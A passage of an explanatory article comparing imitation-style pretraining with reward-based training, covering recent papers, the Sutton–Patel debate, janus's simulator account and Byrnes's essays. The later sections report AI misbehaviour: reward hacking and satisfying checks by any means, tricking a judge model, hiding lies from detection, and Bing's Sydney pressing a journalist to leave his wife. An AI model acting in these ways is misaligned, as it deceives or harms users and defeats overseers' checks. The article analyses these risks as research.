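where p_k is the prediction after pass k, p̄ again comes from a running average of the model, and k₀ is the pass at which that average model would stop. The penalty λ is larger for easy tokens, and training uses only the hard ones.

Ouro-2.6B can make up to four passes. When it could stop early, training cut its average number of passes on hard tokens from 3.51 to 2.28, while its accuracy on them rose from 34.4% to 37.2%. Its score on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, rose from 81.8% to 85.4%. A 1.4-billion-parameter version gained only about one point on hard tokens.

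LoopRPT also applies the log loss to the prediction after each pass, giving more weight to passes that received higher rewards. The model therefore still learns what to predict through cloning, while trial and reward mainly teach it how long to compute.

### Thoughts that a teacher inserts

A base model may write poor thoughts at first, which leaves few good ones for a reward to select. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by cloning a teacher's thoughts first. It adds a stage called mid-training between pretraining and the later stages. The teacher, a 120-billion-parameter model, inserts thoughts into ordinary web and mathematics text, and the student trains on the result with the log loss. The student then writes its own thoughts and continuations for other texts. The teacher model also acts as the judge, giving each continuation one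 point if it matches the real one well enough.

The judge compares meaning instead of exact tokens, so "the cat sat on the rug" might pass where the author wrote "mat". The table shows average scores on five reasoning benchmarks for Llama-3-8B before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

| Mid-training | Before RL on problems | After RL on problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 12.0% |
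| Ordinary text | 10.0% | 16.5% |
| Text with the teacher's thoughts | 22.2% | 34.8% |
| The same, then rewards for its own thoughts | 33.9% | 38.4% |

In the last column, 18 of the 22 points gained over ordinary text come from the teacher's thoughts and 4 from the rewards. Most of the benefit therefore comes from imitating a much larger model that had already learned to reason. As in RLP, the rewards made more difference before the final stage than after it.

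A stronger base model had less to gain. For Qwen3-8B, the mean of the five scores fell from 59.0% to 42.9% after cloning the teacher's thoughts, and rewards brought it back to 59.5%. (The averages printed in the paper are lower, but they don't match its individual scores.)

In another experiment, Tan and colleagues have the judge rank the author's next 128 tokens against alternatives written by the model, instead of treating the author's text as the target. They then use DPO to make the best continuation more likely and the worst one less likely. They tested this on a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with a corpus chosen for its unsafe content. With 16 alternatives per prefix, the average safety score was 91.1, compared with 75.5 for ordinary training on the same corpus.

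This is reward optimisation, and the model imitates the author only when the judge prefers the author's text. The method also depends heavily on what the judge measures, because safe text can still be of poor quality. When Tan and colleagues trained the model to copy one of its own continuations, with no judge, it scored 99.5 on safety but won only 2% of comparisons for quality. They also acknowledge that safe continuations are wrong for some purposes, such as writing a villain's lines in a film script.

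### When the target is a long answer

The rewards above mostly concern a token or a short passage. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, study questions that come with a whole reference answer. The model writes a thought z after question q, and the reward is the log probability of the reference answer a*. Averaged over thoughts, the gradient is

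E_z[ log π(a* | q, z) ∇log π(z | q) + ∇log π(a* | q, z) ].

The first term is a policy gradient, which makes a thought more likely if the answer is probable after it. The second term is behaviour cloning of the answer, with the thought as part of the prefix. RLP has only the first term. The formula separates the two kinds of learning exactly, because the model has no demonstrations of the thought to imitate and learns the answer without trial and error.

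The logarithm matters a great deal for long answers. If the model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, so a reward equal to that probability is effectively zero. If a thought raises each token's probability to 0.55, that reward is still effectively zero, but the log probability rises by 200 × ln 1.1, or about 19.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared several rewards on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 models. On mathematics with short answers, the log-probability reward worked as well as or better than giving a point for each correct answer, and left the model with much lower perplexity. On long answers that no program could check, such as proofs, the model learned almost nothing when rewarded for exact matches or by plain probability. The log-probability reward did about as well as supervised fine-tuning there, but the model's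 thoughts shrank until it was practically just cloning the answers. Rewarding longer thoughts stopped them from shrinking but made the results worse.

This is discouraging for pretraining, because most web text looks more like a long answer than a sum. Yet Hatamizadeh and colleagues found that RLP on question-and-answer pages from the web raised average benchmark scores from 34.2 to 42.1. This may be because they tested the model on mathematics and science problems, where thinking helps, rather than on predicting web pages. RLP also has no cloning term for the model to fall back on when thoughts don't help. Testing both versions on the same general text would help.

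### One loss for every stage

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, work in the other direction. They keep the log loss and bring reinforcement learning into it. For a batch with T tokens to learn from, their loss is

L = −(1/T) Σ w_h log π(a_h | s_h),

where w_h is a weight. Corpus tokens have weight 1 and prompts have weight 0. For a problem with checkable answers, the model writes several answers, and each correct one gets a weight of one divided by the share that were correct. Wrong answers get zero.

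This is MaxRL written as a log loss. Pretraining, mid-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then differ only in which text they train on and how they weight it. Training on the model's own answers is still reward optimisation, as in filtered self-training. But developers can now mix corpus text with the model's successful answers in any proportion, instead of having to finish one stage before starting the next.

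Song and colleagues first tested such mixtures on a 124-million-parameter model, which they pretrained on 20 billion tokens. The model had to work out which floor each person in a tower lives on from clues such as "Zoe lives 3 floors above Ella". A program generated worked solutions for puzzles with six to nine people. In the staged runs, they pretrained the model on web text, then trained it on the solutions, then used reinforcement learning on harder puzzles. In the unified runs, they mixed solutions into the last fifth of pretraining and into all of the reinforcement learning.

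The best staged run solved 24.5% of the test puzzles with eight or nine people and 16.9% of those with ten or eleven. The best unified runs did better on both, and also on puzzles with twelve people, which no run had trained on. However, Song and colleagues tried 25 mixtures in the unified runs and six settings in the staged ones, with two runs of each, so comparing the best results favors the unified approach.

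Staged training did better in several respects:

- At intermediate compute budgets, it reached higher accuracy on the two smaller puzzle sizes. It also often had a better chance of solving them at least once in 16 attempts.
- Before reinforcement learning, the staged run that later did best solved 87% of puzzles like those in the worked solutions, compared with 52% for the best unified model.
- On the eight- and nine-person test puzzles, which combine clues in new ways, the same two models solved 1.9% and 1.3% before reinforcement learning.

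The clearest advantage of mixing was that the model kept its ability to predict web text. Before reinforcement learning, the unified models' loss on web text was at most 2.540 nats per token, almost the same as the 2.537 of a model trained without puzzles. The staged model that later did best had a loss of 12.4, which is worse than the 10.8 from guessing uniformly among the GPT-2 tokeniser's 50,257 tokens. The lowest loss among the staged runs was 4.1. A developer could probably avoid much of this damage by keeping some web text in the middle stage, while leaving the stages otherwise separate.

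The second experiment used a 0.76-billion-parameter model after 354.5 billion tokens of pretraining and 17.7 billion of mid-training. During reinforcement learning on mathematics, Song and colleagues mixed in web text, code, mathematics and other corpus material, which accounted for up to 5% of the tokens. As this proportion rose, mathematics accuracy fell very slightly and coding accuracy also fell. The model predicted held-out mid-training text better than before, whereas staged training made its predictions worse. Stopping the mixing halfway through improved coding accuracy but lost part of the gain in prediction.

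All the models then went through the same reinforcement learning on coding problems. The unified models started behind the staged model but finished with higher accuracy on both coding benchmarks. The model with 5% corpus text did best. On one benchmark, the unified models with less corpus text were no better than the staged model at finding at least one correct program in 16 attempts.

These models are small and mostly learn one task at a time. Song and colleagues also tried averaging the two losses separately and adding them with a fixed coefficient, which often did better on the ten- and eleven-person puzzles. The experiments therefore support mixing the data more strongly than they support any particular loss formula.

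### Whether to begin with rewards

All the training methods compared above start from text or from a model trained on it. In the position paper *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a mistake. A model that predicts text can lower its loss by learning shallow patterns, such as that an equals sign follows a plus sign and a number, without learning to add. Published text also tends to give answers without the steps behind them. Han and colleagues suspect that training on text leaves a model at a local minimum, a point where small changes only make things worse, and that later reinforcement learning can't get it out.

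Han and colleagues take the game of Go as their example. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from rewards. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned from rewards alone and played better. Han and colleagues repeated the comparison on a small 9 × 9 board, using the same network for both approaches. The player trained only on rewards won every game against one trained only to imitate games by the top 100 players. Against players trained first by imitation and then on rewards, it won 66% of games when their training included a weak KL penalty for moving away from imitation (coefficient 0.1), and 92% when the penalty was strong (0.5).

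The Go result is weaker support than it looks, because the reward-only player's advantage depends on the KL penalty. Han and colleagues concede that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both approaches can reach the same optimal policy. This suggests that the penalty holds the other player back more than imitation does. They reply that language models need the penalty because without it they learn to write gibberish that scores well. But Dong and colleagues used no KL penalty, and Hatamizadeh and colleagues got slightly better results without one, so not every reward needs it.

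They also tested language models on simple tasks in two obscure programming languages, Brainf\*\*k and Befunge, where average accuracy was 12% and 29% respectively. The models included GPT-4o and o1, which are now well behind newer ones. o1 did best by far, and it had learned from text first and from rewards afterwards. Its result counts in favour of that order, which Han and colleagues want to replace.

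Exploration is the greatest practical obstacle. A Go program that plays random moves still wins some games against an equally bad opponent, and it can learn from those wins. A language model with random parameters and 40,000 possible tokens would write a given ten-token sentence with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. Han and colleagues agree that reinforcement learning from scratch is infeasible. They propose starting with artificial tasks that use few tokens, then gradually moving to natural language. They also propose keeping knowledge in a separate memory and letting the reasoning network see only a short stretch of text. It is not yet known whether skills learned on the artificial tasks would transfer to natural language.

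*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) explains why the usual order can work so well. The task is to multiply a string of numbers that are each +1 or −1. A small share p of the training texts work through the product one number at a time. The rest give only the final answer, which is extremely hard for a network to predict in a single step when the string is long. The model soon learns the step-by-step method, but uses it only as often as the training texts do. When it skips the steps, it can only guess the answer.

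This explains a sharp threshold at p = 1/3. A long text begins by repeating the first number, and half of the short ones begin with the same symbol. After that symbol, the long texts continue and the short ones stop. A model that always picks the most likely token therefore continues only if p > (1 − p)/2, which means p > 1/3. Below the threshold, it gives short answers and is right half the time, even though it has learned a method that always works.

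Rewards fix this quickly. Suppose p is 0.25 and training keeps only correct answers. All the long answers survive but only half of the short ones, so the share of long answers rises to 0.25/0.625, or 40%, which is above the threshold. Each round doubles the ratio of long answers to short ones, so even if only 1% of the texts were long, six rounds would be enough to pass the threshold. Tsilivis and colleagues tested strings of 50 numbers with p = 0.25. After more than 12 million texts of next-token prediction, accuracy was still at chance. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 100% almost at once, but sometimes failed if they switched to it too early.

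In this task, the model learns a good but rare method by imitation, and rewards then make it use that method often. A model that learned from rewards alone would have to discover a 50-step calculation by chance, while a coin flip would earn the reward half the time. The argument assumes that the corpus contains good demonstrations, which Tsilivis and colleagues consider reasonable for text on the scale of the internet. It applies much less to methods that nobody has written down, which Han and colleagues care about most.

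Tan and colleagues trained a model from random parameters using rewards from a judge, and it won more comparisons for quality than a model trained by next-token prediction. But early in training, their method relies on the original text and a stronger model's rewrites of it, because the model's own continuations are still too poor to be worth rewarding.

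## What the imitation description does and does not tell you about a trained model

Describing pretraining as imitation doesn't imply that the trained model can't become better than the people whose text it copies, or that it has no goals because it only does what those people did. People often infer both from the word "imitation", starting from something true about the training loss.

### Whether a copy can beat the people it copies

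If a model produces every text with the same probability as the writers, its expected return equals theirs under every possible reward. For example, a model that perfectly imitated a collection of chess games would play as well, on average, as the pool of players who produced them.

But some authors in the pool are better than its average, and a prompt can shift the model towards them. People also seldom sample from exactly the distribution a model learned. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a transformer on transcripts of chess games and found that it could sometimes outplay every player in the training set. They proved that sampling at a low temperature can have this effect, and their experiments supported the explanation.

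Suppose half the players in some position choose the best move, and the rest split evenly over four bad ones. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to one. The best move then has a probability of 50% at temperature 1, 80% at 0.5 and more than 99% at 0.2.

The effect adds up over a game. Players who find a good move 90% of the time get through 40 moves without a mistake in only about 1.5% of games. If their mistakes are scattered, the most popular move is good in every position, and a model that always plays it makes no mistakes. It beats all of them using only moves that some of them already play.

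Low temperatures don't help when most players share a misconception. If 60% fall into the same trap and 40% avoid it, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of falling into it to 69%. The sharpened policy is also no longer a copy of the players. The chess result therefore shows that training by imitation alone can produce a winner, but leaves open whether such training can go beyond what anyone in the data knew.

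### When predicting is harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. His example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. The writer picks 53 and 59, multiplies them and writes "3127, 53, 59". A model that processes the line from left to right has to factor 3127 to predict what comes next.

Suppose the writer draws both primes at random from the 21 that have two digits, and lists them in the order drawn. After 3127, the next number is 53 or 59 with equal probability, so the lowest possible loss is ln 2, about 0.69 nats. A model that ignores the product and gives all 21 primes equal probability has a loss of ln 21, about 3.04 nats. Training therefore favours a model that can factor, although the writer only multiplied. If each line gave the primes first, the model would only need to multiply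 too. With much longer primes, factoring becomes far harder than multiplying, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPT models to predict those lines.

His other examples are closer to ordinary text. Scientists report the results of experiments they ran, but a model has to predict those results without running the experiments. An essayist may spend days on a passage that the model has to predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each. Someone who could foresee exactly which mistakes you will make would have to understand more than you do. An actress with that ability could play you, mistakes included, without being prone to them herself.

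These examples show that the log loss favours greater ability even beyond the human level, but not how much of that ability training will produce. One of Yudkowsky's critics points out that a network has limited resources, so we can't tell what it will learn by asking what would be ideal. A list of primes is a tiny part of a corpus with trillions of tokens, and learning to factor numbers just to predict it would be a poor use of parameters. No amount of ability helps predict truly random mistakes, which add to the entropy of the text. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's path puzzle, a model had to plan to reach the lowest loss, but training didn't teach it to.

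A model might also have an ability and not show it. The best prediction for a game between two beginners contains beginners' moves, even if the model could play better. To get better moves, someone has to change the prompt, the sampling method or the training.

### People against models at the same task

*Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) directly compares people and language models on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. One experiment measured how often the first guess was right, and the other measured perplexity. People did consistently worse than GPT-2-large and GPT-Neo-1.3B on both measures, though both models were small even then.

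Bachmann and Nagarajan caution that the models may have won because they store more general knowledge than people do. A reader who has never heard of a minor politician can't supply the surname, however well they reason. The two also caution that a model can predict the next token well and still plan poorly.

The people in these experiments were also predicting someone else's text. An author knows the purpose of the next sentence and would presumably predict it much better than a stranger could. The result still supports Yudkowsky's view that prediction and writing are separate skills, because GPT-2-large predicted web text better than the people did, even though they could easily write better than it could.

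### Copying what people know and copying how they learn

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues for a narrower limit in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). He agrees that imitation can capture deep and wide knowledge. He thinks a model can imitate a person, Joe, as he is today and as he would be after a month of studying category theory. But he doubts that the model can learn how Joe got from one state to the other well enough to do the same in a field that nobody has invented yet.

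Byrnes suggests a test. Suppose AlphaZero learns chess by playing against itself until it reaches a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and we train a transformer on recordings of every stage of its improvement. Byrnes is sure that the transformer couldn't continue improving to 3500 without further changes to its parameters. Cole Wyeth, who debated this with him, thinks that a good enough future imitator could if it played about as many games as AlphaZero does.

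Some of this disagreement is about definitions. If developers regularly updated a model on new material and it kept improving, Byrnes would credit the program that gathers the data and runs the updates, so no system that keeps learning could prove him wrong. One critic defines imitation in a way that protects the opposite conclusion. People invent new fields, so this critic counts a model that can't as a poor imitation of people, not as evidence that imitation has a limit.

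### Whether prediction supplies a goal

Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard reinforcement learning textbook, thinks language models lack a goal, which he considers essential to intelligence. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview for his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that next-token prediction is a language model's goal. Sutton replied that it isn't a goal because it doesn't change the world, since the same tokens arrive whatever the model predicts.

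That is an accurate description of teacher forcing. Sutton also said that there is no ground truth, because nothing in the set-up determines the right thing to say. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so people's advice can be checked against the reward it leads to, but pretraining has no such check.

Sutton went further and said that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. This is too strong, because a corpus also records what happened. When Patel objected that next-token prediction is a prediction about what comes next, Sutton answered that the next token is an action, not the world's response to one. That is true of the command in a forum post, but the error message pasted below it is the computer's response to that command. Sutton's claim that an unexpected reply doesn't change the model is more defensible, at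 least if "change" means a change to its parameters.

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel calls imitation "short horizon RL", with episodes one token long and a reward for predicting the token well. The log loss has the same gradient as such an episode, but the expected reward in that episode is the same for every policy. So this argument doesn't supply the goal that Sutton finds missing.

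Patel's other argument is better. He agrees that predicting people isn't ground truth, but asks whether doing so helps a model learn from ground truth later. Models had by then won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad after training with rewards, and he argues that nobody could have achieved this by starting that training from random parameters. He compares human data to fossil fuels, which will run out but were needed before industry could build solar panels.

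In the interview, Sutton had granted that starting from human knowledge needn't be harmful. He objected that, historically, researchers who start that way tend to get attached to it and then lose to methods that make better use of computation. Patel answers that AlphaGo was already superhuman, despite its start on human games. By this point they disagree about research strategy, and neither relies on pretraining to supply a reward.

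They also disagreed about how much children learn by imitation. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that hunting seals in the Arctic is too complicated for anyone to work out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but called imitation a small addition to trial and error, since nobody gives an infant examples of how to move its muscles.

His point about muscles identifies a real difference between human imitation and behaviour cloning. A child who hears a word still has to discover which tongue movements produce it. A language model in pretraining receives the demonstrator's exact action, in the same vocabulary it will use, so it can use its predictions as actions without further learning.

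Sutton returned to the subject in 2026 in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, alongside Javed, his former student and co-founder of the company Oak Lab. Sutton still considers goals central to the mind, and he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. But he spends more time on another complaint, that a model's parameters never change once people start using it. Prior knowledge and new learning "should be friends", he says. Javed doesn't object to any amount of pretraining as long as the model keeps learning afterwards.

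This complaint has little to do with imitation. A model trained entirely on rewards would have the same fault if it were then frozen, and a model that kept training to imitate new texts every night would avoid it.

### Characters with goals in a model without one

A model that has no goal can still write like someone who has one. In *Simulators*, the pseudonymous researcher janus distinguishes the model (the "simulator") from the characters in its output ("simulacra"). Janus compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern both a person with plans and a falling rock but don't have the person's plans themselves.

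In one of the essay's examples, a model continuing a story about a smuggler works out whom to bribe and how to get a visa. Given a different prompt, the same model could plan on behalf of the customs officers. Its characters can oppose each other in the same scene, and they disappear when it ends.

White and Black are trying to beat each other, but a single model trained on chess transcripts predicts both players' moves, and its loss doesn't depend on who wins. A preference about the result therefore couldn't explain all the moves it predicts.

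janus states the general principle as the "prediction orthogonality thesis". A model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goal, and with any degree of skill up to the limit of its own power. The essay also gives a reason to expect such a model not to resist changes to its prompt. In pretraining, it never generates text that it later has to read, so it has no direct incentive to influence its own input.

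The characters can still cause harm. If someone connects the model to a bank account, the smuggler's plan has the same effects whether or not anything behind the character wants to smuggle. The account also applies only to the extent that the network behaves as the training loss specifies, a condition that janus states at the start.

Yudkowsky rejects both "imitator" and "simulator" and calls GPT models predictors. He thinks both words suggest a mind like the one being copied, plus a small part that decides whom to copy. In his view, working out who is speaking and what they will write next is harder than speaking. His analogy is that someone who can predict how a flint handaxe will chip doesn't have a mind that works mostly like a handaxe. He therefore finds it unlikely that a network trained to predict text would think the way people do.

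Yudkowsky's point, taken as one about training, is no objection to the word "imitation", because behaviour cloning means predicting the demonstrator's next action. It is also compatible with *Simulators*, which uses "simulating" to mean generating text from the predictions. The remaining claim is about how the network works inside. His critics reply that the most efficient way to predict a person's systematic errors may be to reproduce the process that causes them, which would make the network more like the person.

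### The objective and the computation

The log loss depends only on a network's outputs, and different computations can produce the same outputs. Suppose two networks predict chess moves equally well in common positions. One has stored the popular replies, while the other searches for a winning move and then allows for how often players at the relevant skill level would miss it. The two would behave very differently in an unfamiliar position. The second would also contain a working search for winning moves, although nobody rewarded it for winning.

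So an imitation loss can produce the machinery for pursuing a goal, because the demonstrators were pursuing one.

Alex Turner argues in *Four usages of "loss" in AI* that calling a loss function "aligned" with a goal encourages bad habits of thought. He would rather developers say how they want a system to think and act, then explain why training on a particular loss should produce that kind of thinking. He also distinguishes the loss as a calculation from an agent that cares about achieving a low loss.

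An agent that wanted to predict text accurately might steer conversations towards dull, repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Pretraining gives a model no practice at such steering. But a low loss can't prove that a network has no goals, since a network with some unrelated goal might predict just as well. Similarly, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computation led to high reward, and that computation need not involve wanting the reward.

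### Copied behaviour and behaviour found by search

Some writers on AI safety still expect the source of a behaviour to affect how dangerous it is. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence), Byrnes asks how an AI could do something as hard as founding a company and running it for years. Random actions would never succeed, and he sees two explanations that work in practice for how the AI could find the right ones. It might search for actions that lead to the outcomes it values, which he calls consequentialism, or it might do what a skilled person would have done.

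A search accepts any action that scores well. If the objective is to make the user happy, drugging the user may score very well. A penalty for lying easily becomes a penalty only for lies that are caught. Byrnes argues that imitation doesn't have this tendency by default, because the people it copies are mostly not ruthless.

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a reward can quickly overcome this protection. Suppose an imitator would take a drastic action one time in a million, and that action earns one point more reward than any other. The optimal policy multiplies the action's odds by exp(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, its probability rises to about 2%, and with β = 0.05, to 99.8%. Training might never sample such a rare action, but if it does, the action's rarity in human behavior gives little protection.

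Byrnes thinks today's language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, so in *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (2026) he leaves them out of the category of AI that worries him most. But he thinks imitation can't lead to superintelligence. He expects developers either to replace language models with something that searches or to add enough search to make them ruthless too.

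His case depends on how much the later stages contribute. According to one reader's summary, *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026) argues that imitation teaches something at every token, while reinforcement learning needs orders of magnitude more tokens to teach anything new. *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* similarly argues that a pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, even if the episode is tens of thousands of tokens long. When the model succeeds 1% of the time, the score carries only about 0.08 bits per episode on average.

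But the amount of information is a poor measure of the effect on behaviour. In the multiplication task that Tsilivis and colleagues studied, a few rounds of reward made the model always use a method it had rarely used before. Such a change takes very little information, and a change from honest work to cheating might not take much more.

Critics commenting on Byrnes's essay objected that the share of reinforcement learning in training keeps growing, so evidence from older models may already be out of date. They also argued that people pursue goals well enough to build a civilisation and still have social instincts, so a model that copied them faithfully might acquire both. Others doubted that there are only two explanations, since people also learn from surprises, which is neither imitation nor a search for reward. One critic proposed repeating the training that gives a model its good character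 for as long as the model keeps learning.

Byrnes replied that surprises change people's beliefs but don't determine their actions. On character training, he argued that it works because people who write that they will be honest usually go on to be honest, and the model has learned this pattern from their text. As later training moves the parameters further from their pretrained values, there is less reason to expect the pattern to hold. A fixed judge of good character would avoid this problem, but the model might learn to fool the judge.

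He also named results that would count against his view. He would "definitely" be confused if a company trained a model from random parameters using only checkable rewards and the model was not ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model's chain of thought had drifted into unreadable strings and its behaviour was still benign. Both would be useful tests because pretraining would explain little or nothing of the good behaviour. Ordinary deployed models can't settle the question, since their good behaviour might come from any stage of training.

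Some also hope that developers can pick a good character and keep it. According to persona theory, which grew out of the simulator account, later training mostly selects among characters the base model can already play. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) accepts that traits such as helpfulness seem fairly easy to select this way, but describes the theory as incomplete and a risky foundation for making superintelligence safe.

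### The label covers one stage

Today's deployed models receive reward-based training as well as pretraining, so "imitation" describes one stage of their training, not the finished system. RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* illustrates the proportions with Yann LeCun's 2016 cake analogy, in which prediction on internet data is the bulk of the cake, supervised fine-tuning is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry. The lecture adds that for agents, reinforcement learning may now use a larger share of the computation than the analogy suggests.

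According to *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), in the later stages of training a model learns form from supervised fine-tuning, taste from preference tuning, and judgement from training with verifiable rewards.

In *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (2026), Byrnes links each kind of training to a typical fault:

| Training | What earns a good score | Typical fault |
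|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning | Matching the recorded text | Any human vice, such as spite or jealousy |
| RLHF and DPO | Approval from people | Flattery |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Passing an automatic check | Satisfying the check by any means |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Approval from another model | Tricking the judge when a task is hard |

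Byrnes's example for the first row is Sydney, Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, which tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. He says it was trained without any reinforcement learning. One reader objected that the vices in human text explain what kind of misbehaviour Sydney showed, but not why it misbehaved so much more than other models of the time. Byrnes warns that he relies on other people's reports, and that one model can show different faults in different situations.

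The first row also depends on the demonstrator. Developers can fine-tune a model on transcripts from another model that learned to pass automatic checks by any means. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but Byrnes expects the fine-tuned model to be a copy of that ruthless optimiser.
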